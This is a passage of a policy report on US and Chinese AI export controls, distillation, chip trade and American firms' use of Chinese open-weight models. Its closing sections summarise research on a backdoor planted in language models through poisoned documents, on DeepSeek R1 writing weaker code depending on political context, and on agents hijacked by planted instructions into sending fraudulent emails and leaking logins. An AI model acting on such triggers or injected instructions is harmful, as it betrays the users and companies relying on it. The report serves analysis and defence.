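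Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable. On 23 June it sued the government in Washington, in a case that might have answered some of these questions. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's claims that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA. Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, reports that the company dropped the case once access returned. No court ruled on whether access to a model is an export, so the Commerce Department can make the same claim again.

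### Distillation

The strongest practical reason to treat access as a transfer is that a customer can use a model's answers to build a competitor. The customer sends a strong "teacher" model many questions, often difficult problems in coding or mathematics, discards the bad answers, and trains its own "student" model to produce the good ones. If the answers show the teacher's reasoning, the student can learn some of the method as well. The customer never obtains the teacher's weights, and the student may have a quite different architecture.

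*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents on using US models to train Chinese ones. In one November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model. They then assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

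American companies allege distillation on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in ordinary work, so Anthropic could detect the campaigns only by linking accounts. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* reports that the company attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

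These are Anthropic's own counts. They measure how much the developers asked, which is a poor guide to how much their models improved. Even DeepSeek's total, the smallest, is 30 times the number of o1 answers the Shanghai researchers used.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms and data. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and developers still need chips to train the student model.

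Safeguards against distillation may have helped delay at least one Chinese model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Z.AI missed a planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed American companies' improved safeguards. The same person expected new limits on rented computing power to delay the model further, perhaps into 2027 or beyond, so the two effects will be hard to separate. Z.AI did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month. The company says a new design lets this model match others about three to four times its size, which would support the view that Chinese developers do not depend on distillation alone.

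Companies have taken most of the measures against distillation so far. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to train competing systems, though breaking those terms is not in itself a crime. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two changes that Anthropic announced in October. The company stopped users from altering conversation history, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract, and strengthened the isolation between its models.

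The American government has mostly applied diplomatic pressure. At meetings in Chengdu in July, Commerce officials warned Chinese regulators that some of the collecting might be theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft, but made no firm commitment. In September, American authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. As of mid-October, they had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation.

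Regulators would also have to distinguish this from ordinary business, since American developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation can transfer a model's abilities while its weights stay on the server. Millions of carefully chosen answers may transfer a lot, but a single answer transfers almost nothing. The danger could justify licences for bulk use by competing developers, or a duty to identify large customers, but it is a weak reason to require a licence for every foreigner who uses Fable for everyday tasks.

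### Voluntary review with a threat behind it

Ten days before the first letter, President Trump had taken a much gentler approach. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), his executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register, directed agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and the defence of military networks, would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

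Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to select those partners. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order states that its section on model releases does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The June letters nevertheless imposed a licence requirement. This probably did not breach the executive order, because another clause preserves departments' existing legal powers, but it changed what "voluntary" meant. Transformer's opinion article *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

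Two weeks later, on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI voluntarily limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had asked for this limit after officials previewed the model. OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" towards wider release in the following weeks, and complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable.

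At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, explicitly linked the two approaches, saying that developers now know BIS can restrict a model's spread if they skip the voluntary review (S&P Global, 2026). A developer can still decline a review, but it now has to consider that it may receive a letter like Anthropic's.

The administration has not told the public how the reviews work. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose what it contained or who had seen it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

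At the end of that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House, promising stronger internal controls and independent audits. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcing the commitment. Neither the framework nor the commitment gives developers a public standard for when the Commerce Department may cut off a model.

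### Speed against accountability

The main argument for using a letter is speed. A public rule takes months to write, and attackers could use a dangerous model in the meantime. Lutnick's letter took effect at once, and he could then loosen the control in stages, first for selected users of Mythos and then for everyone. The pressure also helped produce a better classifier in less than three weeks. If the Amazon researchers had found a way to access all of Mythos's abilities, few people would have wanted the government to request public comments before acting.

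The same speed let the government act without saying what would count as too dangerous. Is-informed letters usually concern dealings with particular parties, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The four House members asked what evidence would lead the Commerce Department to restore access, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard. The answers matter to other developers, who cannot avoid a control without knowing what triggers it.

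Part of the problem is technical, because the industry has no agreed way to rate how severe a bypass is. Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass on four things: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By the company's account, the June bypass would have scored low on the first because weaker models could do the same work. Government testers would need to do the scoring themselves, since developers have an interest in low scores. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also publish technical limits under a temporary category of the control list, which would at least apply to every developer.

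The State, Defense and Energy Departments review ordinary licence applications, but they had no formal chance to object to this letter. Kessler told the House that an is-informed letter did not need their approval and that this one had not gone through interagency review. He said the government based the decision on its evaluation of the risks, and that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation carries out such assessments. Anthropic says researchers from the centre later tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

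A review by several departments might also have reduced suspicion about the government's motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. These events don't prove that the order was retaliation, but without published criteria or a comparison with other models, the government has little evidence that it wasn't.

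In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the United States lacks both a standard process for evaluating models and proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. If emergency letters expired after a few weeks unless several agencies confirmed them and gave reasons, the government could still act almost as quickly. It could also order a developer to block specific cyber functions before resorting to cutting off every foreign user. Either change would be easier to defend if Congress wrote it into law, as Rozenshtein recommends.

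Much of the harm fell on users in allied countries. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, argues that an order intended to stop attackers hurt the people who defend networks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked the administration to lift it. When Mythos returned on 26 June, it went to American institutions. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. European officials complained about depending on decisions made in Washington.

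Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that Europeans should not see the affair as a deliberate "kill switch" against them, because it may have reflected a real security concern. Americans lost access too, which supports his view of the intent. But a European hospital choosing a supplier still has to plan for interruptions, whatever their cause. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls encourage such buyers to switch to alternatives, even inferior ones, and encourage other countries to develop them.

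## China's export controls on AI

Many of the alternatives for buyers who lose access to an American model are Chinese, and in October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on those too. The draft would require a licence to send some of China's most advanced models abroad, along with know-how for AI agents, computing clusters and chips. Foreigners could still use these models online.

### Two legal routes

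The older of China's two systems is the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology issue under the Foreign Trade Law. KPMG's *商务部会同科技部等部门拟对《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》进行修订* (2023) explains that Chinese law sorts technology into free, restricted and prohibited classes. Companies need a licence to export restricted technology and may not export prohibited technology.

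The catalogue dates from 2001 and covers far more than strategic industries. The ministries' list of changes, *《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》调整内容* (2020), deals with silkworm breeding stock as well as encryption for China's BeiDou navigation satellites. A December 2023 revision cut the catalogue from 164 items to 134, of which 24 were prohibited and 110 restricted, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalogue of technologies subject to export bans, restrictions* (2023).

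Getting an ordinary licence takes two steps. The company first describes the planned export, and the ministries have 30 working days to decide. If they agree, they issue a letter of intent. The company may begin substantive negotiations with the foreign buyer only after receiving this letter. After signing a contract, it applies for the licence, which can take another 15 working days.

The second system is the dual-use list under the Export Control Law of 2020. It covers goods and services as well as technology, and resembles the American system more closely, with end-use controls and lists of foreign organisations. In mid-2026 MOFCOM put 20 Japanese entities on its control list and another 20 on a watch list, according to the Shenzhen trade bulletin *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (深圳市商务发展促进中心, 2026).

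MOFCOM can also use this second route to control know-how. In October 2025, 商务部's *公布对稀土相关技术实施出口管制的决定* (2025) required licences for technology used to mine and refine rare earths and make magnets from them, including drawings, process settings and simulation data. It also covered unlisted items if the exporter knew they would help with such work abroad. That November, MOFCOM suspended the measure for a year under the same truce that led Washington to suspend its rule on subsidiaries of listed companies.

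The ministries have chosen to control AI through the catalogue, which covers know-how but generally not finished products. Under their draft, Huawei would need a technology licence to sell the design of an Ascend chip abroad, but not to sell the chip itself.

The catalogue had already given Beijing a say in the sale of TikTok. In August 2020 President Trump ordered the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell its American business. Two weeks later the ministries revised the catalogue for the first time in 12 years, adding 23 restricted technologies, according to China Daily's *China lists new limits on tech exports*. One was the use of data analysis to recommend content to individual users, which is how TikTok chooses videos. The entry did not name TikTok, but ByteDance now needed Beijing's permission to transfer the algorithm, the most valuable part of the business. When the two governments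 agreed on the outline of a deal in September 2025, a Chinese internet regulator said the deal would include licensing the algorithm.

### What Announcement No. 48 would control

The two ministries published the new draft, Announcement No. 48, on 16 October 2026. It would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 14 of them prohibited and 26 restricted. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) counts 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The ministries took comments until 15 November, and the final rules may differ from the draft.

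*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in a Chinese current-affairs magazine, gives the most detailed account of the AI thresholds. An agent here is a program that plans a task and carries it out over many steps, often using other software.

| Technology | When the draft restricts it |
|---|---|
| Large models | Training took at least 10^26 operations, or the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks in the global top ten for ability |
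| Agents that plan | They handle chains of at least 20 subtasks, break the task down with 80 per cent accuracy and succeed at 90 per cent of the subtasks |
| Groups of agents | At least 60 work together, take no more than twice as long as a single agent and reach 85 per cent consistency |
| Agents that use tools | They support at least 200 outside tools, choose the right one 90 per cent of the time and succeed 90 per cent of the time when combining three or more |
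| Computing clusters | The know-how is for linking and running 10,000 or more AI chips |
| Chip design | Processor, memory or flash-storage designs use advanced methods, such as production at 14 nanometres or below |

The compute threshold for models matches the one the United States used in its abandoned entry on model weights, and efficiently trained models can fall below it here too. The other two tests, parameter count and global rank, catch some of the models it misses. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, too few for the size test, but 荣 places it in the global top ten. A company can count its model's parameters before signing a contract, but it can't be sure how the model will rank on the day of export.

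The agent tests are less demanding than they sound. If an agent succeeds at 90 per cent of its subtasks and cannot recover from a failure, its chance of completing a chain of 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. An agent can therefore meet the planning test but fail at most long tasks, unless it detects its mistakes and tries again. 荣 expects the tests to affect the agent software of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai if those companies transfer it abroad.

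A separate test covers agents that make decisions in real time. To be controlled, an agent must respond within 200 milliseconds while directing at least ten units, beat 90 per cent of people at standard strategy games, and either plan 20 steps ahead or run ten agents at once. Tencent and NetEase have built programs of this kind for video games. Steering a group of military drones is a similar problem, which probably explains why the draft would control the decision-making engine behind the games but not the games themselves.

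The draft controls can cover a model of any size because of the data it was trained on. They restrict the export of models trained on "important data" and prohibit the export of those trained on "core data". Chinese law defines core data as anything that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, people's essential welfare or major public interests. Models can memorise parts of their training data, so someone with the weights might extract some of it. The draft also prohibits exporting high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

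荣 considers the draft's threshold for controlling chip designs rather low. The control would cover leading Chinese designers such as Huawei's HiSilicon and Cambricon, and is meant to keep foreign partners from obtaining their designs through joint ventures. Because Chinese designers sometimes need to send their designs to foreign factories to have chips made, the draft offers simplified licences for production abroad. A designer using a Taiwanese factory could get quick permission from Beijing but still face the American presumption that its chip is controlled.

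### Registration now, licences later

One part of the announcement is already in force. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register on MOFCOM's online system before transferring any of the 40 technologies abroad, and the duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a transcript of the ministry's answers to reporters, lists the main triggers:

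- selling the technology to a foreign owner
- licensing Chinese technology for use abroad
- a change that puts the technology's owner or controller outside China.

Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and must also register exports they had begun but not finished. The ministry says it wants to gauge demand and prevent potential risks. Under the draft, companies must notify officials of an export but do not have to wait for a licence. That notice gives officials time to step in by other means if a transfer is sensitive.

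On 22 October, six days after the duty began, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) calls the companies "cleared" in its headline and quotes a translation in which they "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The original post, 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), says only that they completed the registration formalities, released their technology openly and licensed it for use overseas, and does not mention an approval.

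DeepSeek and MiniMax did not immediately comment. If the post is accurate, the system can process two leading developers within a week, at a time when Beijing wanted to reassure foreign customers. This does not show how officials would treat a model they wanted to keep in China. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, so the announcement did not open foreign markets to the company.

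### Why online use is exempt

MOFCOM's controls apply when restricted technology moves from China to a foreign country. If a company in Oslo sends questions to a model on a server in Hangzhou, the weights stay in Hangzhou and no restricted technology leaves China. If the model's developer installs it on a server in Oslo, the weights cross the border and the developer needs a licence.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
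|---|---|
| Through a website, an app, subscription software or an API (a channel for other companies' programs) | No licence |
| As a light version running on the user's own device | No licence |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| By public release of the weights | Licence, normally automatic |
| As a private copy on a customer's servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

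The exemption for light versions fits the ministry's test less well, because a model that runs on a phone abroad has its weights on that phone. Officials may have reasoned that a model small enough for a phone has lost much of what made the original worth restricting. MOFCOM's answer on online services refers only to restricted models, so it is unclear whether a company could offer foreigners a prohibited model, such as one trained on core data, through an API.

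According to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), the controls do not cover models whose weights are already public, and future open releases can get automatic licences. Developers with an automatic licence skip the ordinary review. The ministry describes the process as 即报即出, roughly "file and export at once".

American law is simpler for anyone who wants to publish weights, because weights posted publicly fall outside the EAR. The Chinese draft treats posting them as an export. This is a small burden while the licence is automatic, but the developer still has to file, so the Chinese government learns of each release of a restricted model. The ministries would also have a procedure in place that they could tighten later.

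### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 per cent more than the draft's limit, so it meets the size test whatever its rank or training compute. But Moonshot released the weights before October, and the draft excludes technology that is already public. 荣 concludes that the new rules will not restrict the open version of K3 in practice. This is a journalist's reading, but it follows closely from the ministries' wording.

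The exclusion covers only what Moonshot has published. A developer that releases weights usually keeps private its training data, much of its training software and what its engineers learned from failed experiments. Moonshot would probably need a licence to sell that know-how to a foreign company, because the draft restricts the core technology of large models and K3 is above the limit.

The draft is stricter about giving unreleased weights to a single known customer than about publishing them. Suppose Moonshot then trained a larger successor and had not yet released it. It could sell access from its servers in China without a licence, and it could publish the weights after filing for an automatic licence. But if a bank in Singapore wanted a private copy before the public release, to keep its customers' data on its own premises, Moonshot would have to go through the ordinary licensing procedure,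 so it might do better to publish the model first.

Excluding openly released models from China's export controls makes more sense as industrial policy than as a way to keep dangerous models from foreigners. Open release has won Chinese developers users around the world, while a private transfer may help a foreign competitor and bring China little in return. The exclusion does not cover Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which has more than 2 trillion parameters, because Baidu has kept its weights closed.

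### Access and possession

China's draft restricts possession of a model but leaves access to it open. In June 2026, by contrast, the United States restricted access to two of Anthropic's models, whose weights stayed on the company's servers.

Limiting access to a running model can stop a foreign hacker from using it, but it also shuts out ordinary customers. Limiting possession keeps a rival from owning the technology, but the hacker can still ask the model for help unless the developer notices and blocks the request.

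Access to online services is also easier to withdraw, as happened to Anthropic's foreign customers, so Beijing can leave its companies' services unrestricted for now and still restrict them later.

Open access to Chinese models has a drawback for China, because it lets foreign developers distil them. Beijing has less reason than Washington to fear this while Chinese models trail American ones, but that would change if a Chinese model took the lead.

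Commercial interests also weigh against requiring a licence for every foreign user. Chinese developers are trying to win foreign customers with low prices, and such a requirement would drive many of them away. Customers who depend on access could still lose it if the policy changes. Gradient Flow's blog post *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, published before the draft, advised companies that build on Chinese open models to keep a backup provider.

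### What Beijing wants from the controls

MOFCOM calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country. Its main safety argument is that terrorists or criminals could attack critical infrastructure with AI that writes and alters malicious code. This argument justifies the draft's entries on cyber tools better than its rules on large models, because foreigners would still have online access to those models.

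Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) gives a reason that fits the rest of the draft better. Chinese analysts told the state newspaper that China used to depend on imported technology and now exports its own, so it has to keep core technologies from leaving the country.

玉渊谭天 contrasts the draft with the American approach, which it accuses of sorting countries into camps. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule did sort countries into tiers, and the Chinese catalogue applies the same thresholds everywhere. But the draft also promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, so a government that joins could get Chinese technology on better terms than one that stays out.

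Gradient Flow reports that officials began closed-door talks in June about going further and limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. MOFCOM led the talks, and the state planning agency was also involved. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the companies consulted included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and that the talks also covered unreleased models. According to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), officials also considered limiting funding for AI start-ups and making the theft or leaking of model technology an offence under the National Security Law.

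It is unclear whether the draft was retaliation for the American order of 12 June that cut off Anthropic's foreign users. The talks started that same month, but 玉渊谭天 says only that officials began preparing the draft in the first half of the year, which could mean before or after the order. The account adds that officials kept adjusting some technical limits to follow developments in the industry, and that the draft reflects many of the companies' concerns and suggestions. Those concerns may be why the October draft did not restrict online access.

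Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, had warned in August against reading too much into a speech in which Xi Jinping encouraged open source. Xi also called in the speech for AI to be secure and controllable, and Webster thought Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two aims. The draft leaves this undecided, because it gives open releases an automatic licence that officials could presumably stop granting automatically. A column in Singapore's Straits Times, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), similarly argues that Beijing is leaving the supply open while making clear that it can close it. 荣 also sees the list as a bargaining chip in international talks on AI.

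The best evidence for any of these readings will come when a Chinese developer wants to publish a model clearly ahead of its American competitors. If the developer gets an automatic licence, the fear that Beijing will close off its best models will look exaggerated.

### The unwinding of Meta's purchase of Manus

Beijing has been stricter about foreigners buying AI companies. Manus, a Chinese start-up, became well known in spring 2025 for an AI agent that could carry out tasks for users. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. In December Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion and build the agent into its own products.

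Within two weeks, several Chinese ministries had opened an investigation. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement and was independent again. Although Manus had by then been based in Singapore for about a year, Beijing could still force one of the largest American technology companies to give it up.

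The authorities used investment law because the catalogue had no entry for AI agents. 荣 argues that the case helped push Beijing towards the new controls. A State Council regulation on outbound investment, in force since 1 July, governs how companies move themselves and their shares abroad. The catalogue would specify which technologies they can't freely take with them.

Under the registration duty, a start-up like Manus would have to notify MOFCOM when it transferred a listed technology to a Singaporean parent, months before any American buyer appeared. Once the final catalogue is in force, it would need a licence for the transfer. A Chinese start-up that moves its headquarters to Singapore may avoid the American licence requirement for renting advanced chips, but it would need Beijing's permission to transfer its best technology there.

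## Keeping out the rival's chips and models

A Chinese company that wants to buy Nvidia's H200 chip needs Washington's approval to export it and Beijing's approval to import it. Washington opened the way to these sales in January 2026, but for much of that year Beijing's approval was harder to get. The United States also has an import it does not want, Chinese open-weight models, which American companies download for free.

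### The legal tools

The simplest way for a government to refuse a foreign product is to stop buying it. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and from hiring contractors that relied on it. A procurement ban doesn't require border inspections, because a company that wants public money must state that it complies, and the government can sue if the statement is false.

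The Commerce Department can also block private purchases. A 2019 executive order lets it prohibit deals in information technology from companies subject to a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia, if the deals pose an unacceptable risk. The department used this power in 2024 to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States, and in January 2025 to phase Chinese software out of new internet-connected cars.

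Model weights would be a harder case. The order rests on an emergency-powers statute that exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied on that exemption when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A website that gives away Chinese weights could claim the same exemption.

Chinese officials often put less in writing. They instruct customs officers to hold a product, or call in the largest buyers and advise them not to order it. They can reverse such instructions within days. Outsiders usually learn of them from leaks, so most accounts of China's chip restrictions depend on unnamed sources.

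### Quotas and customs instructions

Beijing's resistance to Nvidia predates the H200. In July 2025, two weeks after Washington agreed to resume sales of the weaker H20, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The suspicion had some basis, since American legislators had proposed requiring exported chips to report their location.

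Quotas protect Chinese chipmakers more directly. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026), a newsletter article, describes rules in Shanghai and other cities that make state-owned data centres buy more than half their chips from domestic suppliers. A centre that needs 10,000 chips must buy at least 5,001 Chinese ones, even if Nvidia's are faster and the centre's engineers have to maintain two sets of software. In November 2025 Reuters reported a stricter national instruction that barred foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any they had installed.

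When Washington eased its rule on the H200 in January 2026, Chinese customs agents received instructions to block the chip, according to Jordamøn. Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad, but the American easing covered only chips for use in China or Macau. Chips for a ByteDance data centre in Malaysia would therefore have met Beijing's terms but probably not Washington's, while chips for one in Guizhou would have met Washington's terms but not Beijing's.

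Hong Kong offered a partial way out. American export law treats the city as part of China, but it lies outside the mainland's customs border. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters story based on Financial Times reporting, says regulators told companies they could ship the chips there. But Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* points out that Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them. With their servers and cooling, 100,000 H200s would draw about 140 megawatts.

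### How many H200s arrived

In April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips on the mainland, a tenth of what their American licences allowed. Beijing was approving imports case by case (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

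Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October represent roughly 100,000 chips, some of which may have stayed in Hong Kong. The number in mainland China is therefore probably between the 20,000 reported in August and 100,000.

EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* repeats an estimate that 600,000 chips are waiting in Hong Kong. That is hard to reconcile with those sales, because at about $24,000 each the chips would have cost more than $14 billion. Nvidia may still own many of them, or the estimate may be too high.

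Prices on the mainland suggest that buyers still wanted more chips, and Beijing's policy of self-sufficiency is raising costs for Chinese companies. On 21 October a university's procurement notice listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or over $60,000, more than twice the price implied by Nvidia's sales. A university buying two cards pays more than a large customer such as ByteDance would, but EconoTimes also found a quote for an eight-chip server at roughly triple the price a year earlier. Jordamøn reports that bulk orders from ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba also pushed up prices for Huawei's Ascend chips by about 20 per cent.

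Nvidia doesn't need these customers for now. Its licensed Chinese sales came to about 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion it earned from data centres that quarter. Nvidia left China out of its November forecast, but it had done the same in August, so the omission doesn't rule out further sales.

### American companies and Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares these models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which small American phone companies kept buying after official warnings because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment.

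The investigators examined three companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model (Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026)).

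Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading open-model site over the preceding year, according to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post on the investigation. In *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a congressional commission on China, Luong counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen alone.

Download counts are a rough measure of how much a model is used. A test server that fetches the same file every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that downloads a model once and runs it for millions of customers adds one. Spending figures are no better a measure, because neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything.

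Price explains much of the adoption. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (fragments of text) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both scored the same on a combined index of ability that Luong cites. American developers offered few free alternatives of similar quality. The best American open-weight model ranked tenth in the latest comparison the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones.

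The chairs made 12 recommendations. They want to keep models developed in China out of federal systems and federal contractors' work, with few exceptions, and out of the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure. They also want an American open-weight programme, regular testing of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. Most of the recommendations would need action by Congress or the administration.

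Existing bans are narrower. Early in 2025 the Navy and NASA told staff not to use DeepSeek, and Texas, New York and Virginia barred its app from state government devices. The defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year went further by requiring the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems and keep contractors from using it on defence work. In mid-October 2026 Zhou found that Washington still relied on such procurement bans and had no general ban on Chinese open weights.

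### The difference between an app and a file

Most of the early bans were a response to DeepSeek's app and website, which send users' questions to the company. DeepSeek said in its 2025 privacy policy that it stored this data in China, where the authorities can demand access. In April 2025 the House committee on China called the service "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering on Americans' private data" (CyberScoop).

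Airbnb's arrangement is different because running Qwen on a server in Virginia sends nothing to Hangzhou unless the software around it opens a connection. The two chairs accept that American hosting substantially reduces the risk to users' data. Their remaining concerns are about what the developer trained into the weights.

| Concern | Chinese company's app or online service | Weights on the user's own servers |
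|---|---|---|
| User data goes to China | Yes | No, unless other software sends it |
| Developer changes the model later | Possible at any time | Only if the user installs a new version |
| Slanted or censored answers | From the weights and from added filters | From the weights, though retraining can reduce them |
| Hidden behaviour from training | Possible | Possible |
| Weak safeguards | Developer can repair them | User must add protection |

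### What tests of the weights have found

The security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek's R1 for hidden behaviour in 2025. Its researchers ran the downloaded model, so no filter on DeepSeek's website could affect the results. They gave it ordinary programming tasks and added details that should not matter, such as the customer's location. About 19 per cent of the programs had serious security flaws when the request contained no politically sensitive detail, compared with 27 per cent when it was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused to write code for the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong in 45 per cent of attempts, sometimes after writing a full plan in its reasoning.

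CrowdStrike suggested that training DeepSeek's model to follow the Chinese government's line on subjects such as Tibet might have had side effects on the code it writes. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had trained the model to sabotage anyone. For an ordinary American buyer, the baseline of 19 per cent matters more than the increase, because few of the buyer's requests will mention such subjects. Any company that uses code the model writes should check it.

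A deliberate back door would be much harder to find. In October 2025 Anthropic, the British AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant one in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The models behaved normally until a prompt contained a particular phrase, then produced gibberish. A tester who does not know the phrase could ask a million questions and see nothing wrong. The CrowdStrike results do not show a back door in R1, but ordinary tests cannot rule one out. Nor can they rule one out in an American model, though its developer can be sued in an American court.

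In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre compared three DeepSeek models, run on its own servers, with leading American models. It gave agents based on the models a task and planted malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents using the American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and passed on users' login details. An agent with access to email can therefore leak data even when a company runs its own copy of the model with no link to China.

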